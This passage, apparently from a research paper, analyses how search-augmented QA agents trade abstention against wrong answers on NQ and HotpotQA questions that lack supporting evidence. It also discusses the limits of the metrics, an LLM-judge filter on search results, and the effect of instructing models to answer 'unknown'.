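| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Adding these questions to a benchmark wouldn't help if the score stayed the same. Search-R1 has higher accuracy both with and without the evidence, so it would lead on accuracy whatever the mix of questions. Reliability and RA-F1 don't correct this, because both are multiples of accuracy. An agent with no correct answers scores 0 on both, whether it abstained every time or invented every answer. On the NQ questions without evidence, Search-R1 would score about 6% on both measures and Qwen3-32B would score 0%. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives about −87 points for Search-R1 and −0.4 points for Qwen3-32B.

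Testing a change only on questions with evidence, or only on questions without it, can give the wrong impression. In another run, a language model judged the search results, and the tool returned only those the judge accepted. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate without evidence rose from 41% to 57%, but its accuracy with evidence fell from 54% to 45% because the judge also rejected useful passages.

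Such tests take a lot of work to build. Chandradevan and colleagues started with 2,837 NQ questions and kept 257. Before the last step, they had 748 questions whose evidence the search engine could find. They then dropped 491 because another highly ranked passage still contained the answer after the deletion. The remaining questions have answers that appear in few places, so they may not be typical of what people ask.

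The harm done by a wrong answer can also determine whether it helps to tell a model to answer "unknown" when it lacks supporting evidence. On the NQ questions without evidence, this instruction cut Qwen3-32B's wrong answers by 9.7 points and its correct ones by 0.4, so it helps unless a wrong answer does almost no harm. For Claude Opus 5.5, it removed about eight correct answers for every wrong one, so on those questions it would help a user only if a wrong answer did more than about eight times as much harm as a correct answer did good.
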